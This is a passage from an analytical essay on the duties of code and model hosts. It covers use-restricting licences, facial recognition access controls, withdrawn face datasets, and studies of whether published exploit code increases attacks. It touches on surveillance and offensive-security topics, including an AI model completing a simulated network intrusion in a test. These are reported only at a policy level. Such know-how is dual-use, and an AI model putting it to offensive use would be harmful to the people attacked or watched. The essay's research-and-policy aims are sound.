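Nearly all the restrictions are simple prohibitions, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), which covers 77 clauses from seven licences. The licence for the original Stable Diffusion, for instance, forbids using the model to generate information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. A ban on surveillance could be just as short: "You may not use this model to track people without their consent."

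Even that sentence would forbid a shop's people counter and a system that watches for people falling onto railway tracks, because both track people without asking them. A developer who wants to allow these could forbid only *unlawful* tracking, but then a government could escape the ban by making its own tracking lawful. Developers may also try to make models perform badly in forbidden areas, as *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) suggests. This might work for a language model, but a detector that could not recognise people would be useless in a car.

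A restriction also has to carry over to modified versions of the model. Licences usually handle this by requiring anyone who shares the model or a version of it to pass the terms on. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, requires anyone who shares Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. This works only if everyone complies, and Laufer and colleagues found signs that many people don't. They compared models on Hugging Face with the models they came from, and found that licence changes were mostly from restrictive terms towards permissive ones. They could order the licences so that 84 per cent of the changes went in the same direction. Some models whose licence barred commercial use, for example, had descendants under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything.

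That 84 per cent is a share of licence changes, not of derivatives, so it doesn't show how often a restriction disappears. A family of models could produce the same figure even if nearly every descendant kept its licence. Some of the changes may be carelessness by uploaders who picked the first licence on the menu, but someone who downloads the descendant still sees only the permissive terms.

Most models have no such restriction in the first place. McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1 per cent used licences with behavioural clauses and 61.5 per cent used open-source ones. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5 per cent of 1.7 million is more than the number that had licences. On that reading, about 79,000 models had licences that restricted how people could use them, less than 5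 per cent of the total. Many developers avoid such terms on principle, because the open-source movement regards the freedom to run software for any purpose as essential.

### Who could enforce a ban

Suppose the police force's re-identification model did come with a licence that banned tracking people. Normally only the developer who granted the licence could sue for breach of it, because neither the marchers nor the host are parties to it. The developer would first have to discover the breach, and McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for this as "severely lacking". They mention one possible aid, *watermarking*, which hides a recognisable pattern in a model's output. It suits models that generate text or pictures, because their output often becomes public. A re-identification model produces lists of numbers that stay inside the police system, so nobody outside could check them for a pattern.

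Even if the developer found out, it would need the money to sue a police force, possibly in a foreign court. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. No lawsuit over a surveillance clause appears to be publicly known.

Hosts have occasionally enforced use restrictions themselves. Hugging Face did so with one of the Xi Jinping singing models, on the ground that the voice software's licence forbade political uses. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face at first redacted the record of the request. After journalists wrote about a draft of their paper, the company restored part of the record and said the rights holder had made the request.

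The case shows that a restriction set far upstream can lead to the removal of a model made by somebody else. This was possible only because the model was public and anyone could hear its output. If a police force modifies a model and keeps its version to itself, the host has no copy of that version to remove.

### How far the duty reaches

Hosts know that some of their users will spy on people, but they cannot tell which downloads to refuse, and refusing all of them would also deny detectors to carmakers and railways. A host has no duty to prevent surveillance with a general vision model that people download and run themselves, because it cannot reasonably do so.

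When an uploader states a model's purpose, the host can act without knowing where the model is used. Acharya and colleagues cite reports that Chinese security forces use facial recognition to monitor 13 million Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. A host could remove a model advertised for picking out Uyghurs in a crowd. Existing rules probably allow this, since GitHub bans content that is "discriminatory or abusive toward any individual or group" and Hugging Face bans content promoting discrimination. An explicit rule against tools for tracking people by ethnicity or religion would be clearer.

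A host can also check whether derivatives keep the parent model's licence, without knowing how people use them. Hugging Face's terms already forbid users to remove references to a licence, and many model pages name the model they come from. A program could compare the two licences and prompt the uploader to explain any change, which would take the host little effort. Uploaders could avoid the check by not naming the parent model, and a correct licence wouldn't stop a determined police force. But a cautious company or a city's lawyers would see from the licence that the developer had forbidden what they were planning.

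Documentation works in a similar way. A page might explain that a re-identification model often confuses people in similar uniforms, or that its developer tested it only in daylight. This helps a railway that wants to avoid accusing the wrong person. It doesn't stop a buyer who wants to track people accurately, and better documentation might even help that buyer choose a model. Hosts should encourage documentation for the sake of honest users, but they shouldn't present it as protection against surveillance.

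*Export screening* means checking customers against lists of countries, companies and people that a government has barred from receiving certain goods. Roboflow forbids users to upload or process material that export laws restrict. Screening makes some sense for a paid service, where the host knows who is paying, but for free downloads the host may have only an internet address, which a user can easily disguise. Screening by country can also block harmless uses, such as a student in a sanctioned country downloading a traffic detector. It also misses much surveillance, such as police recording marchers in a country that isn't sanctioned, because governments mostly watch their own residents, and Kalluri and colleagues note that the major users of surveillance technology include liberal democracies.

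The duty is much stronger when a host does the work itself. Hugging Face's terms list expert support and computers for running models among its paid services. A police force that bought them would be a named customer with a contract and probably a sales contact. The host's staff could ask what the cameras were for before agreeing to help. They might get a false answer, but if the customer told them that the system would record who attends protests, they would be in the same position as the shop employee sent to cut the lock.

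## Choosing who gets access: facial recognition

A vendor that runs facial recognition on its own computers knows who its customers are, and since 2020 several large vendors have refused to serve some of them, mostly police forces. Other companies let any paying subscriber search the web for a stranger's face, and programmers give recognition software away on GitHub with almost no conditions. These services and programs use much the same underlying technology but have very different rules about who may use them.

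### From a face to a match

The software first finds a face in a picture. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, commonly 128 or 512 of them. As in re-identification, two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To compare two faces, the software scores how close their lists are. If the score is above a *threshold* set by the operator, the software reports a match.

Microsoft, which sells facial recognition through its Azure cloud service, warns customers that a match score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. Lowering the threshold for a match means rejecting fewer genuine matches, such as pairs in which one photograph is ten years old, but accepting more strangers.

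In *verification*, or one-to-one matching, the software compares two faces. A banking app might compare a customer's selfie with the photo on their identity card. In *identification*, or one-to-many matching, it compares one face with every face in a database and returns those that score above a threshold. The bank's customer knows about the check and has already given a name, but people may not know they are being identified when a camera picks them out of a crowd or a stranger uploads their holiday photo to a search site.

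Identification also produces far more mistakes, because every extra person in the database is another chance to match a stranger. If the software wrongly matches two strangers in a fraction f of comparisons, a search of N people gives N × f false matches on average. With an invented error rate of one in 100,000, the numbers look like this:

| Search | Comparisons | Average false matches |
|---|---|---|
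| One selfie against one identity card | 1 | 0.00001 |
| One face against a watchlist of 10,000 people | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| One face against 10 million people | 10 million | 100 |
| 50,000 station passengers against the same watchlist | 500 million | 5,000 |

Suppose 20 people on the watchlist pass through the station and the system detects them all. It raises about 5,020 alerts that day, and 5,000 of them are wrong.

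The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a real test of this kind in 2018 with Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition. It compared photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and got 28 incorrect matches, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. That is 28 errors in about 13.4 million comparisons, or one in 480,000, but the software still mistook roughly one member in 19 for someone who had been arrested.

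Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent. *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (Route Fifty, 2018) reports that a spokesperson called this acceptable for photos of hot dogs or chairs but not for identifying people. Amazon repeated the test at 99 per cent with a database 30 times as large and got no false matches. However, Amazon was testing its own product and did not report how many genuine matches the stricter setting would miss. Its objection also counts against it, because if 80 per cent is unsuitable for police work, a vendor that knows it is selling to the police could set a higher default for them.

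### Vendors that turn customers away

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, three large vendors restricted sales of facial recognition within a week. Fortune (2020) reported that IBM told Congress it would stop selling the technology for the foreseeable future. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was strong regulation grounded in human rights.

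Microsoft now has the most elaborate controls. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition, and gave existing customers a year to do the same. Applicants register, choose a use from an approved list and go through vetting. Microsoft accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, and may later ask them to reconfirm their details.

The approved uses are fairly specific. A company may check a new customer's identity, let staff into a building without cards, or find an actor in a film archive. A government may search for a missing person or respond to an emergency that threatens someone's life. Under certain conditions, it may also help prosecute or defend a suspect the police have already caught. Microsoft still bans all use by American state and local police. It also forbids police anywhere in the world from using live recognition on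 body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in the street. No one has to register to use the functions that only find or blur faces, so a newspaper can hide bystanders' faces without approval.

The gate also keeps out harmless people. In June 2025, a developer testing the service on a few pictures, one of them named "mom.jpeg", received an error. To get access, the developer had to fill out an application form that asked for a company email address, which the developer didn't have (Swarnkar, 2025, *Unable to query Azure AI face API*, Microsoft's help forum). A stalker working alone would face the same obstacle, and Microsoft is evidently willing to turn both away.

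Amazon's moratorium on police use of facial recognition is still in force but does not cover every use. The company extended it "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published in May 2026 apply it to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, except when they are looking for missing persons. The same terms set conditions for law enforcement agencies that compare faces in criminal investigations, which suggests that the moratorium does not cover all such agencies. A trained person must examine the evidence before acting on a match, and the agency must tell the public that it uses the technology. The agency also needs independent approval, such as a warrant, for sustained surveillance of one person, unless there is an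 emergency.

Amazon seems to read it that way too. When Computer Weekly asked about the FBI's use of Rekognition, the company said nothing in the US government's disclosure showed a breach. A former employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK police, which Amazon denies (Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the contracts are private.

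IBM appeared to go furthest. TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* reported that IBM had also halted research and development. But IBM's promise concerned "general purpose" software. In 2023 it won a contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that would include face matching, and maintained that this was consistent with its promise. IBM has therefore withdrawn a ready-made product but has not left the field.

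Vendors can enforce restrictions on facial recognition by closing accounts. The price would deter almost nobody. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* list a storage charge of $0.01 a month per 1,000 faces, so storing 10 million costs about $100 a month, plus search fees. A police force that Microsoft or Amazon rejects can still buy from a specialist, so the restrictions leave the police with fewer suppliers but still able to get the technology.

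### Services that search the web for a face

Customers of Microsoft and Amazon must supply their own database of pictures. Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* gives a limit of a million people per group. Clearview AI and PimEyes sell access to databases they have already built from pictures on the web, and such a database is much harder to obtain than the software.

Clearview copied billions of photographs from websites, including social networks, and sells searches of them mainly to the police. PimEyes lets anyone upload a picture of a face and find other pictures of that face online, and subscribers can also see which pages the pictures came from. Its terms allow people to search only for themselves, but PimEyes doesn't verify that they do.

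Before running a search, PimEyes could check that people are looking for their own faces by asking for a live selfie and comparing it with the uploaded picture, much as a bank does when someone opens an account. This would stop most casual stalkers, but it would also block some good uses, such as checking whether the man in a dating profile has stolen someone else's photographs. PimEyes can already refuse some searches, since in 2023 it began blocking those for children's faces.

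Regulators have had trouble making these companies change. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that European law didn't apply to it. The Dutch authority said earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, and began looking into whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes in 2022, but PimEyes is also registered outside the EU.

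The ACLU won more from Clearview by suing it in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed not to offer its database to most private businesses and individuals anywhere in the United States, but it could keep selling to the police in most states. Microsoft also restricts who can buy its facial recognition, but it refuses to sell to American police, who are nearly all of Clearview's customers. Clearview's restriction therefore gives people more protection from a violent ex-partner, while Microsoft's gives them more protection from the police.

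### Libraries anyone can install

Programmers can use face_recognition, DeepFace or InsightFace, three popular collections of code on GitHub, without going through a vendor or being vetted. The code for all three is under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. InsightFace's trained models are licensed only for non-commercial research. DeepFace gives access to models by various developers, and its maintainers tell users to check each model's licence.

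A non-commercial licence is a weak barrier to surveillance because a ban on commercial use doesn't cover stalking by individuals. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) points out that government use isn't "commercial" either, although it can raise equal or greater concerns.

GitHub has no rule against facial recognition software, but its ban on posting biometric data could cover a file of face measurements labelled with people's names. Restricting the data rather than the software is sensible. A facial recognition library can sort family photographs or unlock a door, but it cannot name a stranger until somebody gives it labelled pictures of that person. A file of strangers' faces and names lets the library identify them, and GitHub can remove that file without judging the software.

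Beginners may also trust the libraries too much. The page for face_recognition advertises 99.38 per cent accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs that researchers have used since 2007 to test one-to-one matching. If half the errors were strangers wrongly matched and half were genuine pairs wrongly rejected, about 0.6 per cent of comparisons between strangers would produce a match. A search of 10,000 people at the same threshold would then return around 60 wrong names. A host could reasonably ask authors to explain in one sentence how checking one face differs from searching thousands.

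### Smart glasses and the I-XRAY demonstration

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system they called I-XRAY. When one of them looked at a stranger through Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, a phone displayed the stranger's name and other personal details, in some cases a home address. The students built the system by connecting the glasses to existing services, including PimEyes and online people directories, without inventing any new recognition technology. They did not release their code, and they published advice on removing one's details from such services.

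One way to work out who lowered the barrier is to consider what would have changed without each part. The students could have used a phone instead of the glasses, though people would have been more likely to notice. Without the directories, they would still have learned many names, but fewer addresses. They could not have got from a face to a name without PimEyes or a similar service. Without the students, anyone could still have carried out the same steps by hand.

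The face search service therefore did the most to make this possible. It was also best placed to prevent it, because it handled every search and its terms already forbade searching for other people. Meta had no part in the search. It sold a camera that people mostly use to record things like holidays and bicycle rides.

The students made identifying strangers faster, and how much that matters depends on the user. A man obsessed with one woman will spend ten minutes looking her up by hand, so automation makes little difference to her. But someone who wants to identify everyone in a railway carriage would never do it by hand. If the students had published the code, they would have given that ability to people who couldn't have built it, and the host would have had to decide what to do with a project whose page described identifying strangers. A purpose test would easily catch such a project,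 but GitHub has no rule that clearly does.

If glasses had facial recognition built in, people would not need to combine the parts themselves. In May 2025 The Information reported that Meta was working on such glasses. In June 2026 WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in Meta's smart glasses app, which was on 50 million phones. The feature was not switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology, but *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company had added core components as early as January. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

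NameTag would have compared faces with profiles stored on the wearer's phone, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). This database would be much smaller than the web, and the harm would have depended on whose profiles it contained. A man with dementia could use such glasses to recognise his neighbours, who might happily agree to be included. The same feature would be much more dangerous if Meta added profiles from its social networks. Bystanders can't tell where the profiles came from. They also can't rely on the glasses' recording light, which Horne reports some owners have physically disabled.

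Meta could withdraw NameTag because it controlled the app and had not yet switched the feature on. Researchers who released face datasets for anyone to download did not have that control when they changed their minds.

### What happened to withdrawn face datasets

In 2016, Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million photographs from the web, to help others train and test facial recognition software. Peng and colleagues put the number of people in it at about 10,000, while *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives about 100,000. They were supposed to be celebrities, but many were ordinary people with an online presence, and nobody had asked for their consent. The same year, Duke University researchers released DukeMTMC, a set of video footage for testing software that follows people from camera to camera. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts that eight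 cameras had filmed people on campus in 2014, also without their consent.

In 2019 the *Financial Times* and the artists and researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace reported that companies linked to mass surveillance were using both datasets. The datasets' creators took them down that spring. To find out what had become of the datasets, Peng and colleagues then collected papers that cited them or anything made from them, sampled about a fifth, and read each sampled paper to see whether its authors had actually used the data.

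| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Places still offering the original | 2 | None found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Of these, uses of the original dataset | 11 | 1 |

Since the sample covered about a fifth of the papers, the full collection probably contains around 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. Withdrawal clearly didn't end the use of either dataset, though some of the researchers may have started before it or never heard of it. It may have deterred some people, but there is no way to know how many more would have used the data if it had stayed up.

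Peng and colleagues found that most of the continued use came through derivatives. One cropped version of DukeMTMC, made for re-identification, accounted for 63 of the dataset's 73 uses. Trained models accounted for 26 of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M. These models contain no photographs, so deleting the pictures does not affect them.

Taking down the websites also removed information that might have discouraged people from using the data. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave users no ethical reason to stop. One of DukeMTMC's creators did apologise for filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections, but did so in the student newspaper. People kept asking on Reddit where to find copies. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M, which barred commercial use and redistribution, disappeared with its site. Of 21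 GitHub repositories with models trained on the data, only three included the ban on commercial use.

Labeled Faces in the Wild was never withdrawn, but in 2019 its creators added a warning that nobody should use it to conclude that software was suitable for any commercial purpose. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems advertised with their scores on it, including a claimed 99.88 per cent. By then other researchers had built at least 20 further datasets on top of it, as Narayanan noted in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*.

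### Late removal and control at release

After a dataset is withdrawn, its host can still leave a notice where the file used to be, explaining why people should no longer use the data, as *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends. The host can also look for derivatives on its own site. All 20 of the repositories that still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M were on GitHub, which Microsoft had bought the year before it withdrew the dataset. The dataset's licence forbade sharing derivatives. It is unclear whether that covered trained models, but Microsoft could at least have written to the 20 uploaders.

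Controlling access at release can achieve more, because copies and derivatives don't exist yet. Peng and colleagues suggest that creators of riskier datasets decide each access request separately, and that people ask permission before sharing a derivative unless it belongs to an approved category. The creators would then also know whom to contact if they later withdrew the data. A recipient could still leak the files, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model, and recipients' promises are hard to enforce once they have the data. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) gives the example of MegaFace, another face dataset, which companies obtained although 69 per cent of its pictures carried licences that prohibited commercial use.

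Such controls would also have had drawbacks. Researchers used MS-Celeb-1M to build Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset for testing whether facial recognition works equally well for people of different races. Strict controls might have delayed or prevented that work. Dataset creators also told Peng and colleagues that creating datasets already earns little credit, and that extra duties might discourage them further.

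For DukeMTMC, though, a question on the upload form about whether the people in the pictures had agreed to be in them would have been enough to reveal a problem. The answer was already no on the day of release, and the uploader could have given it in a minute. The same question would have identified the problem with MS-Celeb-1M. It would have been less useful for Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose creators took the pictures from news stories when facial recognition was too poor for most practical uses. The worry that companies would use the dataset to sell unreliable systems arose about a decade later, when the software had improved, so a host that checked only at release would have missed it.

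## Added harm: what exploit code shows

When a host takes down a dataset, puts an exploit behind a login or turns a customer away, somebody always loses something. The host therefore needs some reason to think that the restriction prevents harm and doesn't just move it to another website. The argument for a duty began from the premise that easier access adds harm. Exploit code is a good test of that premise because researchers have compared the publication of software flaws and exploits with records of attacks for about 20 years.

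### Harm with easy access and harm without it

*Added harm* is the harm that happens when a tool is easy to get, minus the harm that would happen if it were hard to get. Suppose 1,000 criminals download an exploit from a host and each attacks five companies, for a total of 5,000 attacks. If the host had removed the exploit, 300 of them would have given up. The other 700 would have found a copy elsewhere, but the search would have left them time to attack only four companies each, for a total of 2,800 attacks. Easy access therefore added 2,200 attacks. In this invented case, removal prevents 44 per cent of the attacks even though 70 per cent of the blocked users still get the exploit, because those users lose time searching and the rest give up.

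Added harm can also be negative. Publishing the exploit may prevent more attacks than it causes if it prompts enough companies to test and patch their servers.

Nobody can watch the same month twice, once with the exploit online and once without. Researchers have to estimate the missing half of the comparison, and people who argue about open models often leave it out. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for filling it in. They call the result *marginal risk*, the extra risk that open-weight models create compared with closed models or older technology. One of their examples is a model that searches software for flaws:

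1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is hackers, small groups or states looking for flaws to attack.
2. Describe the risk that exists already. Attackers had Metasploit and *fuzzers*, programs that feed software strange inputs until it breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in several layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model.
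5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. Defenders can run the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would spend money on using them.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low for automated flaw-finding but considerable for sexual deepfakes. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found gaps in six of the studies. They added that a study with gaps isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't by itself show that open models add risk.

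Some of the paper's authors worked for Hugging Face, GitHub or Meta, which all share open models, though they wrote in a personal capacity. A critic of open models can use the same six steps and reach a different answer, and the paper's February 2024 answer on software flaws is now dated. An open-weight model has since written working browser exploits in a test. This doesn't prove that criminals have succeeded, but it makes the empty fourth step much less reassuring.

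The framework leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, as its authors acknowledge. The result also depends on what people compare a release with. An exploit on GitHub adds little harm if ten other sites offer it, but the host of each site could make the same argument, as could each person who dumped waste in Barry's river. A host therefore has to estimate both what it would prevent by acting alone and what all the hosts would prevent if they followed the same rule.

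### Supply, capability, attempts and injury

People often support claims about harm with numbers that measure *supply* (how many tools are available), *capability* (what a tool can do in a test) or *attempts* (the attacks that people launch). Only *injury*, meaning what the victims lose, is harm, and almost none of the research on exploits measures it.

The supply of exploit code is the easiest to count, but the counts vary. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 flaws and found that about 4 per cent had public exploit code within a year. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, searched 13 databases with no time limit and found a proof of concept for 21 per cent of the flaws in CVE, the international catalogue of publicly known flaws. *GitHub Engagement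 Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that GitHub has been the leading place to share exploits since 2018, and that the median wait between a flaw's entry in CVE and the first exploit on GitHub fell from six days in 2024 to one day in 2025.

A lot of this code doesn't work. The security firm VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, and reports that much of the growing share written by AI was broken or fake. Dang and colleagues had eight people try to reproduce 150 flaws from published reports, and they managed only 42 (28 per cent) directly. But when the researchers filled in missing details from other sources and used language models to diagnose errors, the success rate rose to 79 per cent. Deliberate mistakes like the ones Nguyen Jang left in his Exchange exploit probably slow fewer people down than they did in 2021.

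Capability tests have the opposite problem, because they can make an attack look easier than it is. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is not open-weight, completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, as Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

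Security firms count attempted attacks with sensors in their customers' networks. A sensor may record an attack on software that the customer doesn't have. It may also record a tester the customer hired, since testers also use public exploits. The data may not show whether an attack succeeded, so a hospital that loses its patient records can look the same as a bank that blocks the same attack.

### Attacks after a flaw becomes public

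In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) made an early attempt to measure the effect of publication. They estimated how often attackers targeted a flaw before and after it was disclosed or patched. According to Mosk's summary, they found that both disclosure and the release of a patch make attacks more frequent in the short run.

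A patch can attract attacks because it shows attackers where the flaw was, as Microsoft's patches showed Jang. Since nobody wants hosts to suppress patches, the added harm of an exploit comes only from what it gives attackers beyond what they can learn from the patch.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the targeted systems. The total volume of attacks did not change, according to a summary on a Temple University course page, but attackers moved earlier and were more active while the flaw was still useful to them.

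An earlier attack can easily do more harm because fewer people have installed the patch. If Mitra and Ransbotham are right, a host could reduce harm by delaying an exploit's publication, even if the delay didn't reduce the number of attacks.

### The Kenna studies

The largest studies come from Kenna Security, which sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. Kenna supplied the data and paid the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse it.

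Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) covers 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers were known to have exploited, out of more than 18,000 published that year. On average, exploitation came 47 days earlier for flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch than for those whose code came out afterwards.

A year later, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) repeated the comparison and found a difference of 98 days. It used almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, of which attackers were known to have exploited only 3.7 per cent. The larger difference doesn't mean that the problem had doubled, because, as the analysts warn, the gap between the two groups grows over time and a longer study therefore produces a larger average.

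Kenna found that companies took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code had come out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch had come first. Many researchers had hoped for the opposite, that public code would push companies to patch faster.

The 2021 study also compared flaws that had public code with flaws that had none. For every 10,000 flaws, its percentages work out as follows:

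| | Exploited | No exploitation seen |
|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 130 | 520 |
| No known public code | 240 | 9,110 |

Attackers exploited 20 per cent of the flaws with public exploit code and 2.6 per cent of the others. Flaws with code were therefore nearly eight times as likely to be exploited, though the code may not have caused the difference. Among the exploited flaws, those with code attracted almost 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organisations.

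Defenders of publication can cite the same table, since about two thirds of the exploited flaws (240 of 370) had no known public exploit code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* adds that many attacks don't need exploit code. In an SQL injection, for example, the attacker types database commands into a badly built web form.

Although about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code, most recorded attacks were on flaws that had it. If each of the 130 flaws with code attracted 15 times as much activity as each of the 240 without, the 130 accounted for about 89 per cent of all the activity.

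### What else could explain the link

None of this shows how many attacks would have happened without the code. A flaw in a popular email server interests both researchers, who write exploits for it, and criminals, who attack it. Exploits and attacks would therefore be correlated even if no criminal ever used a researcher's code. Kenna's analysts made a similar point in 2020 about exploits and patches, which tend to appear at about the same time. They thought the most likely reason was that everybody had realised the flaw was important. The figure of 15 times therefore compares flaws that people cared about with flaws that many people ignored.

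Kenna's own comparison of about 50 software vendors fits this explanation. Attackers exploited Adobe's flaws far more often than any other vendor's, but Drupal and Apple had the largest shares of flaws with public exploit code. The analysts called the relationship between public code and exploitation "fairly loose".

A better test is to compare attacks on the same flaw before and after someone publishes an exploit for it. The first report in the series, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detections of attacks rose fivefold when the code came out. A flaw's popularity can't explain that rise as easily. However, researchers may publish an exploit because attacks have just begun to spread, in which case attacks would have risen anyway.

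Public code also helps security firms write *signatures*, descriptions that let their sensors recognise an attack, so a sensor may start to report attacks that were already happening. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), which presents a way to turn exploits into detection rules automatically, examined 45 flaws. For 33 of them, a public proof of concept written in Python appeared a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule.

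Kenna itself raised this possibility in a press release, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), and tested it the following year. If signatures merely revealed hidden attacks, detections should jump on the day a signature came into use. For 17 per cent of exploited flaws, the first known attack did fall on that day. But less than 0.2 per cent of all recorded attack activity did, and when code came out before the patch, signatures tended to arrive later. That is a good answer for the 98 days, but a less convincing one for the 15-fold difference in activity, because a sensor with no signature for a flaw will usually record nothing, however many attacks there are.

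Another problem is that Kenna timed exploitation from the release of the patch, so a late patch makes attacks look early. Suppose researchers disclose two flaws on 1 January, and attacks on both begin on 1 March. The first flaw gets its patch on 1 January. The second gets its patch on 1 April, and somebody publishes an exploit for it in February. Attacks on the first flaw then begin 59 days after its patch, and attacks on the second begin 31 days before its patch. The flaw with the published exploit appears to be attacked 90 days sooner, although attacks on both began on the same day. Late patches could also explain why companies took ten days longer to fix flaws, since Kenna timed repairs from the flaw's publication and companies can't install a patch before it is released.

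Kenna had a commercial interest in the result too, because it sold advice on which flaws were urgent and stood to gain if customers believed that public exploit code made a flaw urgent. Its chief technology officer, Ed Bellis, said the 2021 research "should remove any doubt", which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports. But Kenna published enough detail for readers to find the weak points, and it had no obvious reason to want researchers to stop publishing exploits.

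Public code probably does speed up some attacks and spread them more widely. Criminals can build it into their tools and scan thousands of companies with little effort, and Mitra and Ransbotham found a similar pattern years before Kenna did. But neither 98 days nor 15 times is an estimate of added harm, and the real effect is likely to be much smaller.

The analysts advised researchers to leave more time between a patch and the publication of an exploit. They praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, for waiting an extra 30 days before releasing full details. A participant in GitHub's 2021 discussion proposed the same delay for ready-to-run exploits. The evidence supports a delay better than permanent removal, since publication most clearly affects when attacks happen.

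### More exploits without more exploited flaws

Two papers from November 2026 give further reasons not to use supply as a measure of attacks. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. The companies soon disclosed far more flaws than before, and outsiders kept writing exploits for these flaws. The number of the companies' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to that of other large firms outside China.

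After the launch, attackers still exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months, about the same number as before. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most promising flaws, and describes the supply of exploits and their use as "only loosely linked".

Mosk's figures for the period before the launch support the same conclusion. One of the groups Mosk compares with the Glasswing companies contains thousands of other vendors, from Samsung and Siemens to makers of website plugins. Exploit code was public for 4.6 per cent of the Glasswing companies' flaws and 4.8 per cent of these vendors', nearly the same share. Yet attackers exploited 2.4 per cent of the Glasswing companies' flaws and only 1.5 per cent of the other vendors'. Attackers evidently care about what a product is and who uses it, not just whether exploit code is available.

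This is only partly reassuring. Exploited flaws are rare, so the data can rule out a doubling but not a moderate increase. The extra exploits were also for extra flaws, many of which attackers may never have wanted, so Mosk's result doesn't show what happens when someone publishes code for a flaw that already interests criminals. Mosk's result also counts exploited flaws, whereas Kenna's 15-fold figure measures how much activity each one attracted. Attackers could choose the same number of flaws every month and still attack the ones with public code much more heavily.

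Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, found in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* that a database can record the supply of exploit code as its use without anybody noticing. They were measuring how long attackers exploit flaws before a patch appears. In their first attempt, 458 flaws seemed to have been exploited before they were publicly disclosed.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy then traced each date to its source. A program that collected entries from Exploit-DB, a public library of exploits, had recorded every entry as an attack. Those entries supplied 40 per cent of the exploitation dates. When they relabelled the entries as published exploits, the number of cases fell from 458 to 86.

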